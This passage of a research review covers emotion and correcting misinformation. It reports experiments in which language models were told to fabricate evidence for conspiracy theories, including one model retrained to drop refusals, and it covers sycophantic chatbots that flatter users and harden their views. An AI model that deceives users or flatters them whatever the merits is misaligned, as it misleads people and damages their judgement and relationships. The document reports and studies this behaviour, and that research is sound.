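The researchers directly tested whether emotion strengthens the continued influence effect and found that it didn't. But they chose to study the moderate emotion that a news report might produce, so stronger feelings could have a different effect. The comparison group also read about a plane crash, which is upsetting whatever the cause. The two reports described different events, so the experiments didn't test whether emotional wording makes the same claim harder to correct.

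An older result seems to conflict with this one. In 1997, Edwards and Bryan found that when people were supposed to disregard evidence, emotional evidence continued to influence their judgement more than unemotional evidence did. But an instruction to disregard evidence, like one a judge might give a jury, doesn't mean the evidence is false. People may find it easier to drop a claim they know is wrong than to ignore one that could be true.

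Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, tested wording more directly by taking false claims from fact-checking websites and writing a plain and an emotional version of each. In two experiments with about 1,000 people each, some participants saw a fact-check before rating their belief in the claims.

Without a fact-check, people believed the emotional versions less, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. With one, they had little belief in either version. The drop in belief was therefore smaller for the emotional versions, by 41% in one experiment and 33% in the other. This reflects their lower starting point rather than resistance to correction.

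In a third experiment, emotional language reduced belief in both true and false headlines, but the reduction was two and a half times as large for the false ones. The effect varied a lot between claims, so emotional wording won't always make people more sceptical.

People in these experiments saw the fact-check before giving any rating, so they had little time to form a belief that the fact-check would have to undo. This is an important limit on what the experiments can show about resistance to correction, because a claim that someone has repeated to friends for a month might be harder to give up.

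The reader's mood may have a different effect from the wording. In their first two experiments, Phillips and colleagues found that people in a more negative mood believed the false claims slightly more. They also cite an experiment by Martel, Pennycook and Rand in which putting people in an emotional state increased their belief in false headlines. Weeks, in *Emotions, Partisanship, and Misperceptions*, found that anger led people to judge uncorrected political misinformation in a more partisan way, but that corrections made people's beliefs more accurate.

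### Liking that survives the belief

A correction can change a belief without fully changing the feeling that came with it. Sherman and Kim (2002), in *Affective Perseverance*, showed this with Chinese characters, which they chose because their American students had no opinions about them. The students learned an English meaning for each of 20 characters, half of them pleasant, such as "peace", and half unpleasant, such as "disease". In most of the experiments, the students then saw the characters in pairs and chose the one they liked better.

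After a short break, the researchers told the students that these meanings were wrong and taught them new ones. In three experiments the new meanings were neutral, such as "calendar". In the fourth, characters with pleasant meanings received unpleasant ones and vice versa. The table shows how often students preferred the character that originally had a pleasant meaning. A rate of 50% would mean no preference.

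| New meanings | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 73.7% | 59.6% |
| Neutral, with no earlier choice | – | 57.5% |
| Neutral, with a book to check them in | 70.0% | 59.5% |
| Opposite in feeling | 63.4% | 35.6% |

In the two experiments that measured the preference both before and after the neutral corrections, about 41% and 48% of it remained. To check that students weren't just trying to be consistent, the second experiment left out the earlier choice. Students still preferred the characters whose original meanings were pleasant.

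Their beliefs about the meanings changed much more completely. At the end of the experiment with the book, the students chose which of three words came closest to each character's meaning. They chose a word close to the new meaning 84.2% of the time, one close to the old meaning 10.0% of the time, and the opposite of the old meaning 5.8% of the time. The last two figures didn't differ significantly, so there was little sign that anyone still believed the old meanings. The preference also persisted in pairs where students chose the right meaning for both characters.

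Each experiment had only about 20 students, and they had little at stake in whether they liked a Chinese character. The test also can't separate lingering liking from lingering dislike. A student who had lost the warm feeling from "peace" but still felt uneasy about the character for "disease" would make the same choice as one who still had the warm feeling.

Sherman and Kim point to a more serious example from medicine. Lerman and colleagues contacted women who had had suspicious mammograms but turned out not to have cancer. Many were still anxious about breast cancer. But this wasn't an experiment, and some of the women may have been worrying about a real risk that the false alarm had brought to mind.

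### Disliking someone after a false accusation

In politics, the same pattern could damage an innocent person's reputation. In three experiments reported in *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) found that negative information about politicians kept affecting people's attitudes after a successful correction, even when the correction came immediately. She calls these effects belief echoes.

*Maladies in the Misinformation Marketplace* (Thorson and Stohler, 2018) describes an experiment in which some people read an article containing a false claim about a candidate and then a correction. Others read the article without the correction, and a third group saw neither. The correction eliminated belief in the claim, but people who had read both still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the claim.

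An invented example shows how both can be true. A newspaper reports that Anna Reed, a candidate for mayor, took money from a property developer. It then explains that the money went to someone else with the same name. Suppose the ratings and beliefs come out as follows.

| What people read | Share who believe she took the money | Rating of Reed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the money | 3% | 60 |
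| The accusation | 70% | 35 |
| The accusation and the correction | 3% | 54 |

The correction has brought belief back to where it would have been without the accusation, but it has restored only 19 of the 25 points that Reed lost. A reader in the last group would say that Reed didn't take the money, yet might vote for her opponent because something about her seems unpleasant. In the original form of the continued influence effect, the reader would instead use the false claim to explain an event, for example by saying that Reed supported a building project because the developer had paid her.

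*Belief Echoes* (2014), the doctoral dissertation behind Thorson's article, describes two ways this can happen. In an affective belief echo, the accusation makes a stronger impression than the correction, mostly without the reader noticing. In a cognitive belief echo, the reader knows the accusation was false but infers that other bad things about the candidate are more likely to be true. Affective echoes occurred among supporters of both parties, while cognitive echoes were more likely when the accusation fitted the reader's politics.

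A cognitive echo can be reasonable. Suppose 10 out of 100 candidates are corrupt, and 20% of the corrupt ones and 10% of the honest ones face false accusations. Then two corrupt candidates and nine honest ones are falsely accused, so 18% of the falsely accused are corrupt, compared with 10% of all candidates. But this reasoning doesn't apply to Reed, because a confusion over names is not evidence about her character.

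### A larger replication and some exceptions

In *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with 27 invented candidates and social media posts about them. Each participant saw some candidates with an accusation and a refutation, some with only an accusation, and some with neither. The refutations explained how the false accusation had come about, so they didn't leave the gap in the explanation that weakens a simple retraction.

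People still rated the wrongly accused candidates lower than those nobody had accused. Immediately after the posts, the difference was 0.56 standard deviations in the first experiment (437 people) and 0.50 in the second (517 people). About half an hour later it was 0.27 in both experiments, and in the second it was still 0.27 two days later. People were also less likely to choose the wrongly accused candidates in an imaginary election.

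The refutations repaired most of the damage. Ratings fell from people's first impressions by 0.39 and 0.36 standard deviations after a refuted accusation, compared with 1.29 and 1.34 after an unrefuted one. Corrections are therefore still worth making, even though the echo limits what they can achieve.

Forgetting the refutation doesn't seem to explain the lower ratings. The ratings were still lower when Cohen and colleagues looked only at cases where people later recognised which posts they had seen about a candidate. The same check gave less clear results for choices between candidates, probably because few cases were left to analyse.

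After two days, people remembered the accusations better than the refutations. Cohen and colleagues suspect the accusations' emotional force was responsible. People who said they relied more on intuition were also more affected by the refuted accusations, although the correlations were only 0.28 and 0.14. But the researchers didn't compare an emotional accusation with an unemotional one, so it's unclear from their results how much emotion contributed.

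Other experiments have found that feelings did not outlast the correction. Cohen and colleagues cite one in which a retraction fully repaired the reputation of an ordinary person who had been accused, and a second set in which some people overcorrected and ended up with a better opinion of the person. These experiments told people a lot about one person, while Cohen and colleagues showed their own participants two posts about each of many candidates. People may find it easier to revise an impression when they have only one person to think about.

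In three experiments, Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler (2013) found that when positive information about a politician turned out to be false, people punished the politician instead of continuing to like them. At least in politics, a feeling therefore seems more likely to linger after a false accusation than after false praise.

Real corrections also tend to come later than those in experiments. Nyhan and Reifler (2015) give the example of Ted Stevens, an American senator who lost his seat in 2008 after a corruption conviction. The conviction was thrown out because of misconduct by the prosecutors, but only after the election.

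### How long emotional attitudes last

Most opinions are never corrected, so it also matters whether emotional ones fade more slowly. Rocklage and Luttrell's *Attitudes Based on Feelings* measured emotion mainly through the words people chose. In one study, people picked adjectives the day after Christmas to describe a gift they had received. Choosing "delightful" suggests a more emotional opinion than choosing "worthwhile", even if two people like their gifts equally.

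People whose first reaction to a gift was more emotional had changed their opinion of it less a month later, particularly if they liked it. Rocklage and Luttrell found the same pattern in opinions of 40 brands. In an analysis of 75,000 online reviews, people who wrote more emotionally in their first review also stayed closer to that opinion when they wrote again, sometimes years later.

These results are correlations, and people who were delighted by a gift in December may have kept their opinion in January because the gift was still delightful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Opinions and Attitudes Can Last When They Are Based on Emotion* describes the final study, which was an experiment. Some people read encyclopedia-style facts about an invented sea animal, while others read about a swimmer's encounter with one. Those who read the swimmer's story formed attitudes that changed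 less over time.

This is good evidence that an emotional message can have a more lasting effect than a plain one. But the emotional message was a story and the plain one was a list of facts, so the story form may have helped. The experiment also didn't include a correction.

In a survey of more than 1,000 people, only 15% thought that opinions based on feelings would be more stable than those based on rational analysis. Someone who reads a stirring message may therefore assume that its influence will wear off and see no need to check its facts.

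Earlier research found that attitudes tend to hold up better against a direct challenge when people see them as a matter of right and wrong. Luttrell and Togans (2021), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, found in five studies covering 19 topics that such attitudes also change less over time. An emotional text might therefore produce a more resistant belief if it persuades people that an issue is a moral one. But people can hold a moral view calmly, or feel strongly about something that isn't a moral issue, such as a restaurant, so these results don't show that emotion alone would be enough.

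### Emotional and factual counter-arguments

If facts don't fully remove a feeling, an emotional reply might work better. In 1990, Kari Edwards tested this idea by comparing attitudes that began with a feeling to those that began with information. To create a feeling, she showed people a happy or angry face, too briefly for them to notice, before showing them a Chinese character. Describing the character's good or bad features afterwards did little to change the preference the face had created. Emotional persuasion changed such attitudes more.

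Fabrigar and Petty reached a similar conclusion in 1999. They worried that earlier experiments had confused emotion with first-hand experience, since tasting a drink differs from reading about it in other ways besides emotion. When they used written passages to create both kinds of attitude and to deliver both kinds of appeal, emotional appeals still worked better against emotional attitudes. Researchers call this a matching effect because the most effective appeal has the same basis as the attitude it targets.

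But Millar and Millar found the opposite in 1990. In their experiments, factual arguments did more to change attitudes based on emotion, and emotional arguments did more to change those based on facts. This may be because they studied opinions people already held. Someone who has loved a brand for years may have had plenty of practice resisting competitors' emotional appeals, but may never have compared their prices. People who formed an attitude minutes ago have had no time to develop such defences.

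If this explanation is right, matching should work best soon after someone reads a persuasive text, and a factual reply may work better against an old conviction. But people may also resist facts that contradict an old conviction. Sherman and Kim describe experiments by Edwards and Smith in which people were less willing to believe arguments against their existing views, especially when those views were emotional.

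Sherman and Kim's own fourth experiment supports matching for new attitudes. When characters received new meanings with the opposite feeling, students preferred the newly pleasant ones 64.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as they had preferred the originally pleasant ones. Sherman and Kim conclude that none of the original feeling remained.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The original preference was 13.4 points above chance. If about 40% of it had survived, as in the first experiment, the remainder would have reduced the new preference by roughly 5 points. With only 18 students, the standard error was also 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

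The new feelings in this experiment came from what the characters supposedly meant, not from emotional wording. A calmly worded correction could likewise change people's feelings. Learning that the developer paid someone else with the same name gives readers no reason to like Anna Reed. But if she had in fact refused the money and reported the developer, saying so plainly would give them one.

A calm tone may matter because emotional corrections seem less credible. Phillips and colleagues analysed 58,358 Community Notes, which are corrections and context that users add to posts on X. As the share of negative language rose from low to high, the predicted chance that someone would rate a note helpful fell from 63% to 49%. This is only a correlation, and angry notes may be more common on subjects where people disagree about everything. But it suggests that an emotional correction could lose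 some readers' trust before it can change how they feel.

### Which effects of emotion the evidence supports

The evidence that emotion makes views last longer is strongest when nothing challenges those views. Rocklage and Luttrell found this effect in several settings and in an experiment that compared an emotional message with a plain one. The evidence that emotion makes people hold on to a false factual claim is much weaker. The claim about a terrorist attack was no harder to retract than the one about bad weather, and emotional wording made people believe false headlines less from the start.

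Evaluations of a person or thing can clearly outlast the belief that produced them, but the experiments on false accusations don't show that more emotional wording would leave more dislike after a correction. To test that, researchers would need to correct a plain and an emotional version of the same accusation and measure belief and liking separately. Studies of corrections after AI persuasion would also need both measures, because asking people only whether they still believe a claim could miss a change in how they feel about the people it accused.

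## Conspiracy beliefs raised by AI and then corrected

Psychologists usually study corrections using false reports written by people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tests what happens when one chatbot misleads people and another then corrects it. Its four experiments involved 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued against the theory or to one that argued for it, which they call "bunking".

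People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and only those who started between 25 and 75 took part. They could send up to ten messages but averaged four or five. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that other researchers had retrained to stop refusing harmful requests. The second used the ordinary GPT-4o, the third used the same model with an instruction to stick to the truth, and the fourth used four of the strongest models available at the time. The models were allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

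### How far belief moved

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was about as good at raising belief as at lowering it. Three of the four newer models could also do both.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the conspiracy | Fall in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points | 82.1% |
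| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points | 88.6% |

Every group was exposed to persuasion, so these changes are measured from people's own first ratings. Answering the same question twice may explain a little of the change, but it can't explain why two randomly chosen groups moved so far in opposite directions. Of the three models, Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the political experiments, in which fabricated information didn't make a model more persuasive.

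Arguing for and against a conspiracy changed beliefs by similar amounts on average, but arguing against it more often produced very large changes, such as 40 points or more. This may be because one good fact can disprove a theory, while suggestive evidence can rarely prove one.

People said the model that promoted the conspiracy made stronger arguments, gave them more new information and was more collaborative than the model that argued against it. Their trust in AI also rose more. But the paper is inconsistent here. In its pooled analysis of all four experiments, the model that argued against the conspiracy got slightly higher ratings, and the difference in trust was only 0.09 standard deviations. Either way, people rated the AI little or no worse for having misled them, so a company that collected ratings right after these conversations would see little sign of a problem.

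In the fourth experiment, people also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately believe, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. But nobody published anything, and an unspoken belief can still affect how someone votes or whether they take a vaccine.

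### How the correction worked

Everyone who had talked to a model that promoted a conspiracy received a two-stage correction in the same session, right after they rated their belief again and answered the other questions.

First, participants read a notice saying that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm they understood that they had probably seen false claims. Then they talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and was told to identify and rebut each false claim. Afterwards they rated their belief a third time. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard arguments against the conspiracy also had a corrective conversation, and their belief stayed at the lower level.

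After the correction, people on average believed the conspiracy less than they had before the first chatbot raised their belief in it. By the simplest measure of resistance to correction, none of that increase remained.

That measure could still miss some lasting influence. The corrective chatbot took back the first one's claims and also gave people reasons to doubt a theory they had been unsure about from the start. In a hypothetical example, a man's belief starts at 50, rises to 65 after the first conversation and drops to 44 after the correction. If the same corrective arguments would have taken him from 50 to 36 without the first conversation, the false persuasion is still adding 8 points, even though he finished below where he started. Checking for this would take a comparison group, as in studies of the continued influence effect. Here, that group would receive the corrective conversation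 without being misled first.

The correction also had advantages that few real corrections have. It arrived within minutes, before people had time to repeat the claims to friends or build other opinions on them. It answered the exact claims each person had read, and it came with an admission that the first chatbot was unreliable. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot in everyday life may see only a general fact-check months later, if at all. People may also have inferred from the notice what answer the researchers expected.

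The result is good evidence that AI persuasion doesn't automatically create beliefs that resist correction, even when it moves people by 20 points, but it is weak evidence about emotion. The researchers had told the persuading models to build the most compelling case they could and argue like a confident expert, rather than to frighten or move anyone. People had also chosen theories they were unsure about, so few of them had much invested in the answer. The third rating measured only belief, so it couldn't detect lingering dislike of whoever the theory accused. That kind of effect survived corrections in the experiments on political candidates.

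### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers withdrew permission to invent evidence and told GPT-4o that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". It then raised belief in conspiracies by only 4.6 points, about a third as much as before, but lowered belief as effectively as it had earlier.

Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model made no real attempt to promote the conspiracy as instructed, often because it began with accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. It must have risen by roughly 8 points in the rest, so true claims can still mislead people. For example, a model could accurately report that American military planners proposed staging attacks in 1962 to justify a war with Cuba, leave out that the president rejected the plan, and let the reader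 draw a conclusion about 9/11. Checking individual claims won't catch this, and a correction that rebuts only false claims wouldn't address it.

In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 behaved as if it had a similar instruction, although the researchers had given it the same permission to lie as the other models. When told to promote a conspiracy, it argued against it in 62.5% of conversations, refused in 15.6% and complied in 21.4%, while the other three models complied in 88–97%. Belief in the conspiracy fell by an average of 14 points among people who talked to GPT-5.2.

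A company can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracies, but in early 2026 this wasn't standard. Such a model also protects only the people who use it. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy can use a different model or retrain one to comply, as the researchers' colleagues did for the first experiment.

### What changes a believer's mind

Earlier experiments also tested correction, in effect, but on people who already believed a conspiracy theory that hadn't come from an AI. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had GPT-4 Turbo argue against each person's theory for about eight minutes. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in a control group in one study and 12.3 points more in another.

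In *Just the Facts*, the same researchers (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) later tested which part of the conversation was responsible by changing one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 believers.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| Inform people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 points |
| Keep replies short | 13.8 points |
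| Present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 points |
| Tell people beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 points |

Only the last version was clearly less effective. In a second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, so some of the 3.8 points may not be due to persuasion.

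Without facts, the model relied on feelings and stories. It acknowledged the emotions behind the belief, and in 91% of conversations its first message asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to directly comparing emotional and factual persuasion, and emotional persuasion worked much worse. The version that only informed people was much less warm than the standard one but worked just as well.

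The comparison put emotional appeals at some disadvantage, because the instruction banned reasoning as well as facts and nobody had tried to make the appeals as good as possible. An appeal to sympathy for 9/11 victims also gives a believer little reason to think that the official account is true, and may make them angrier at the supposed plotters. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more, so emotional appeals might still have a small effect. Still, the experiment shows that sympathy is a poor substitute for evidence when someone already has reasons for a belief.

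Talking to an AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs more than reading a list of facts. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who believed conspiracy theories within days of two events, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and Charlie Kirk's assassination in September 2025. Talking to an AI reduced belief by about 7 points compared with an irrelevant conversation. Belief also fell further than it did with a 15-item fact sheet, by 5.6 points in the Trump case and 6.5 in the Kirk case. So little was known about the man who shot at Trump that the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging people not to draw conclusions yet.

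The full conversation's advantage over the fact sheet seems to come more from addressing a person's own reasons than from the back-and-forth. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to the person had about 79% of the conversation's effect.

### Whether the messenger matters

People might accept a correction from an AI because they think the AI is neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific one. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. They also varied whether the model sounded neutral or human-like.

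Belief in conspiracies fell by about 10 points and belief in the other claims by about 5. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. About a fifth of the people in the expert group suspected that they were talking to an AI, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite people seeing them as AI. If so, the AI label makes chatbots slightly less persuasive. The effect can be larger when people are also warned about political bias. The warnings that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made people less persuaded by an AI and less willing to let one challenge their opinions again.

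A chatbot can sound human without sounding warm. In an interview in To Vima, David Rand, one of the researchers behind *Just the Facts*, described unpublished tests that come closer to varying warmth. An affirming chatbot was no better than a neutral one at reducing conspiracy beliefs. A condescending one was somewhat worse, but only when people knew it was an AI. Together with *Just the Facts*, these tests suggest that a correction doesn't have to be warm, although avoiding rudeness may help.

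### Whether factual persuasion lasts longer

The best evidence of lasting change comes from the first of the 2024 studies. Costello and colleagues followed up with participants after 10 days and after two months, and found no significant rebound in belief either time. Even if everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the paper's rules for screening participants didn't match its analysis code, and a merging error had put stray rows into the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 2,044 people. Their conclusions were unchanged, with belief falling by about 20% and the effect still present two months later. The point estimates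 of 16.8, 12.3 and 12.7 date from before the correction, so they are best treated as approximate.

The political conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were full of facts, yet more than half of their effect was gone after a month, so a change of mind based on facts does not always last. How long it lasts may depend more on the subject than on whether the persuasion used facts or feelings. Someone who learns why the flag seemed to wave on the Moon may never hear a good reply, whereas someone who has changed their mind about immigration will keep hearing the other side. A conspiracy theory is also a claim about what happened, which one decisive fact can settle, while support for a policy depends on many considerations, which can outweigh a fact as it fades from memory.

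There is also no emotional group to compare with. The version of the conversation without facts changed belief so little that there was not much change to track over time, and *Just the Facts* measured belief only immediately after the conversation. So the claim that factual persuasion is more durable remains unproven. Rocklage and Luttrell's experiment with the invented sea animal suggests the opposite, since attitudes that came from a story changed less over time than attitudes that came from facts.

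Some evidence suggests that a factual conversation can change more than the belief it addresses. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes an ADL-supported study in which such conversations durably reduced these beliefs and also made people view Jews more favourably.

The evidence that debunking protects people from believing later conspiracy theories is mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life, two months after the first, people who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second attempt would be hidden from most people. But the conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on what people believed about a mass shooting at a church a few weeks later.

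Nobody knows how long false beliefs last when an AI creates them and nobody corrects them. The researchers who used an AI to promote conspiracy theories rightly corrected all participants before letting them leave, so they could not track how long uncorrected beliefs would have lasted.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether emotional persuasion produces beliefs that are harder to correct, researchers would have to vary the kind of persuasion and the timing of the correction in the same experiment. The false claim would need to be harmless, because some people would go on believing it for a while. It could be about an invented company hiding a fault in its bicycle helmets.

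| First conversation | Correction in the same session | Correction two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional case against the company | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Factual case against the company | Group 3 | Group 4 |
| Unrelated topic | Group 5 | Group 6 |

The two cases would make the same accusation at the same length. The emotional one would describe a boy with a head injury and his mother's grief, while the factual one would give test results and dates. Everyone would later get the same plain correction, saying that the tests had been done on another company's helmets. The last two groups would read the correction without having heard the accusation in the first conversation, so their opinions of the company would provide the comparison that the conspiracy experiments lacked.

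Researchers would ask people what they felt during the first conversation, because a sad story can't test the effect of sadness if it doesn't make people sad. They would measure belief in the fault before and after the correction, and separately ask how much people liked the company and whether they would buy from it. In groups 2 and 4, the belief rating just before the correction would measure persistence, and the change after it would measure resistance to correction.

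The experiment would need roughly 3,500 people across its first four groups, slightly fewer than took part in the four experiments on promoting conspiracies. In *Just the Facts*, individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 21 points. With that much variation, each of the four groups would need about 865 people to give an 80% chance of detecting that a delay adds 4 points more to the surviving belief in the emotional group than in the factual one.

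Few people will care about an invented company for two weeks. A more realistic study could correct false beliefs that people already hold, after asking whether those beliefs came from something moving or something informative. But researchers could not randomly assign people to one kind of source or the other, and people who respond to moving stories may differ in other ways from people who prefer test results.

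## Chatbots that agree with what the user already believes

The chatbots in the conspiracy experiments had instructions to argue for one side. A sycophantic chatbot supports whichever side the user is on, so it can strengthen a belief that no one chose to target. Overall, people's votes show only a weak preference for agreement, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger one when users seemed unwilling to hear disagreement.

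### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate one group's views and question another's. A third group talked about gun control with a model that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about owning cats and dogs.

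*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The disagreeing chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than the control group's. The model without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one. The increases therefore show the effect a deliberately agreeable chatbot can have, and an ordinary one may be more balanced about gun control.

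*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design of the third experiment, which comes closest to separating emotional support from information. The researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and had both the agreeing and the disagreeing chatbots either present facts or leave them out. The agreeing chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeing ones did, but only when the chatbots presented facts. Validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable.

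Flattery may therefore bring people back to a chatbot, while one-sided facts change what they believe. But this comparison is between agreement and disagreement, so opposing facts that pulled people towards the middle may explain some of the gap.

People also considered the chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and the ones that disagreed highly biased. Someone who thinks a one-sided chatbot is neutral has little reason to look for the facts it left out.

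### Personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied beliefs that matter more to the people who hold them. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom other forum members had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments. In two of them, people imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an endorsing or critical chatbot over eight turns. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows the endorsing group's average rating minus the critical group's, on scales from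 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral reply (804 people) | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict (800 people) | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

People also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. One reason may be that the endorsing replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

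The first experiment tested emotional tone. Half of the replies sounded warm, informal and personal, and the other half sounded like a machine. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or to their willingness to make amends. Replies that took the person's side had about the same effect whether they were warm or cold, so agreement mattered much more than tone.

People also trusted the endorsing chatbot more. They rated its competence and integrity 6–9% higher than the critical chatbot's and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. The effect was stronger among people who considered the adviser objective.

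These experiments had no neutral group, so criticism making people doubt themselves may explain part of each difference. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody independently judged who was at fault, so some people who felt more right may have been right, and some who became more willing to apologise may not have been at fault.

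*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, a follow-up by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, looks at longer use. It covers 3,075 people across five studies, one of which lasted three weeks. The researchers conclude that sycophantic AI gives people immediate emotional support but changes how they approach their closest relationships.

### How detailed and confident the answer is

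A chatbot can also make a belief firmer by sounding well informed. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 people rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI's answer. The answers contained either few or many facts, figures and citations. Their tone was hesitant ("it might be"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

Detailed answers moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than sparse ones. Plain answers moved them by 15.6 points on average, emphatic ones by 13.2 and hesitant ones by 10.6. People were more likely to change sides after plain answers than after hesitant ones, but not more likely after emphatic answers than after hesitant ones. An emphatic tone may therefore strengthen or weaken a view without reversing it.

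The AI agreed with the person in about 57% of cases, and its agreement strengthened the person's belief in roughly half of those, or 28.7% of all cases. Becoming surer was often reasonable, because the AI's answers about factual claims were always correct. On opinions, the researchers had the AI support the person half the time, whatever the merits of the view.

### How agreement adds up

Bayes' rule describes how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that an idea is true with the chance that it is false:

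new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the idea is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that her colleagues are trying to get her fired. She describes each new incident to a chatbot, and each time it agrees that they are. She treats it like a perceptive friend who would agree 75% of the time if she were right and 25% if she were wrong, so each agreement triples her odds.

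| What she has heard | Odds | Her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One agreement | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Two agreements | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Three agreements | 27 to 4 | 87% |
| Three agreements, then one honest denial | 9 to 4 | 69% |

If the chatbot always agrees, it would have said the same thing whether or not she was right. The two chances in the formula are then equal, so the odds don't change and she should still be at 20%. She did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot was more likely to agree if she was right.

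The denial in the last row comes from a real friend who is as reliable as she thought the chatbot was. It cancels only one of the three agreements, so she would need three such denials to get back to 20%. If she then asks the chatbot again and it agrees, her confidence returns to 87%.

The friend could do better by showing her that the chatbot also agrees when she claims the opposite. This gives her no new evidence about her colleagues, but it shows that all three agreements were worthless as evidence. If she fully accepts this, her confidence goes straight back to 20%, and the friend's denial then lowers it to 8%. The correction in the conspiracy experiments also combined a warning about the first chatbot with a rebuttal of its claims, which may be part of why it worked so well.

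She could also partly discount the chatbot's agreement. Suppose she knows that it flatters her 60% of the time and otherwise answers like the perceptive friend. It would then agree 90% of the time if she were right and 70% if she were wrong, so three agreements should raise her confidence only to 35%. If it then disagreed, her confidence would fall to 15%, because the chatbot disagrees only when it is answering like the friend, and its disagreement therefore counts as much as the friend's would.

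### Simulated delusional spirals

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations of this kind. A delusional spiral is a conversation in which a user becomes steadily more confident of something false. The simulated user starts at 50% on a question such as whether vaccines are safe, and each of the 100 rounds has four steps:

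1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as her current belief suggests.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
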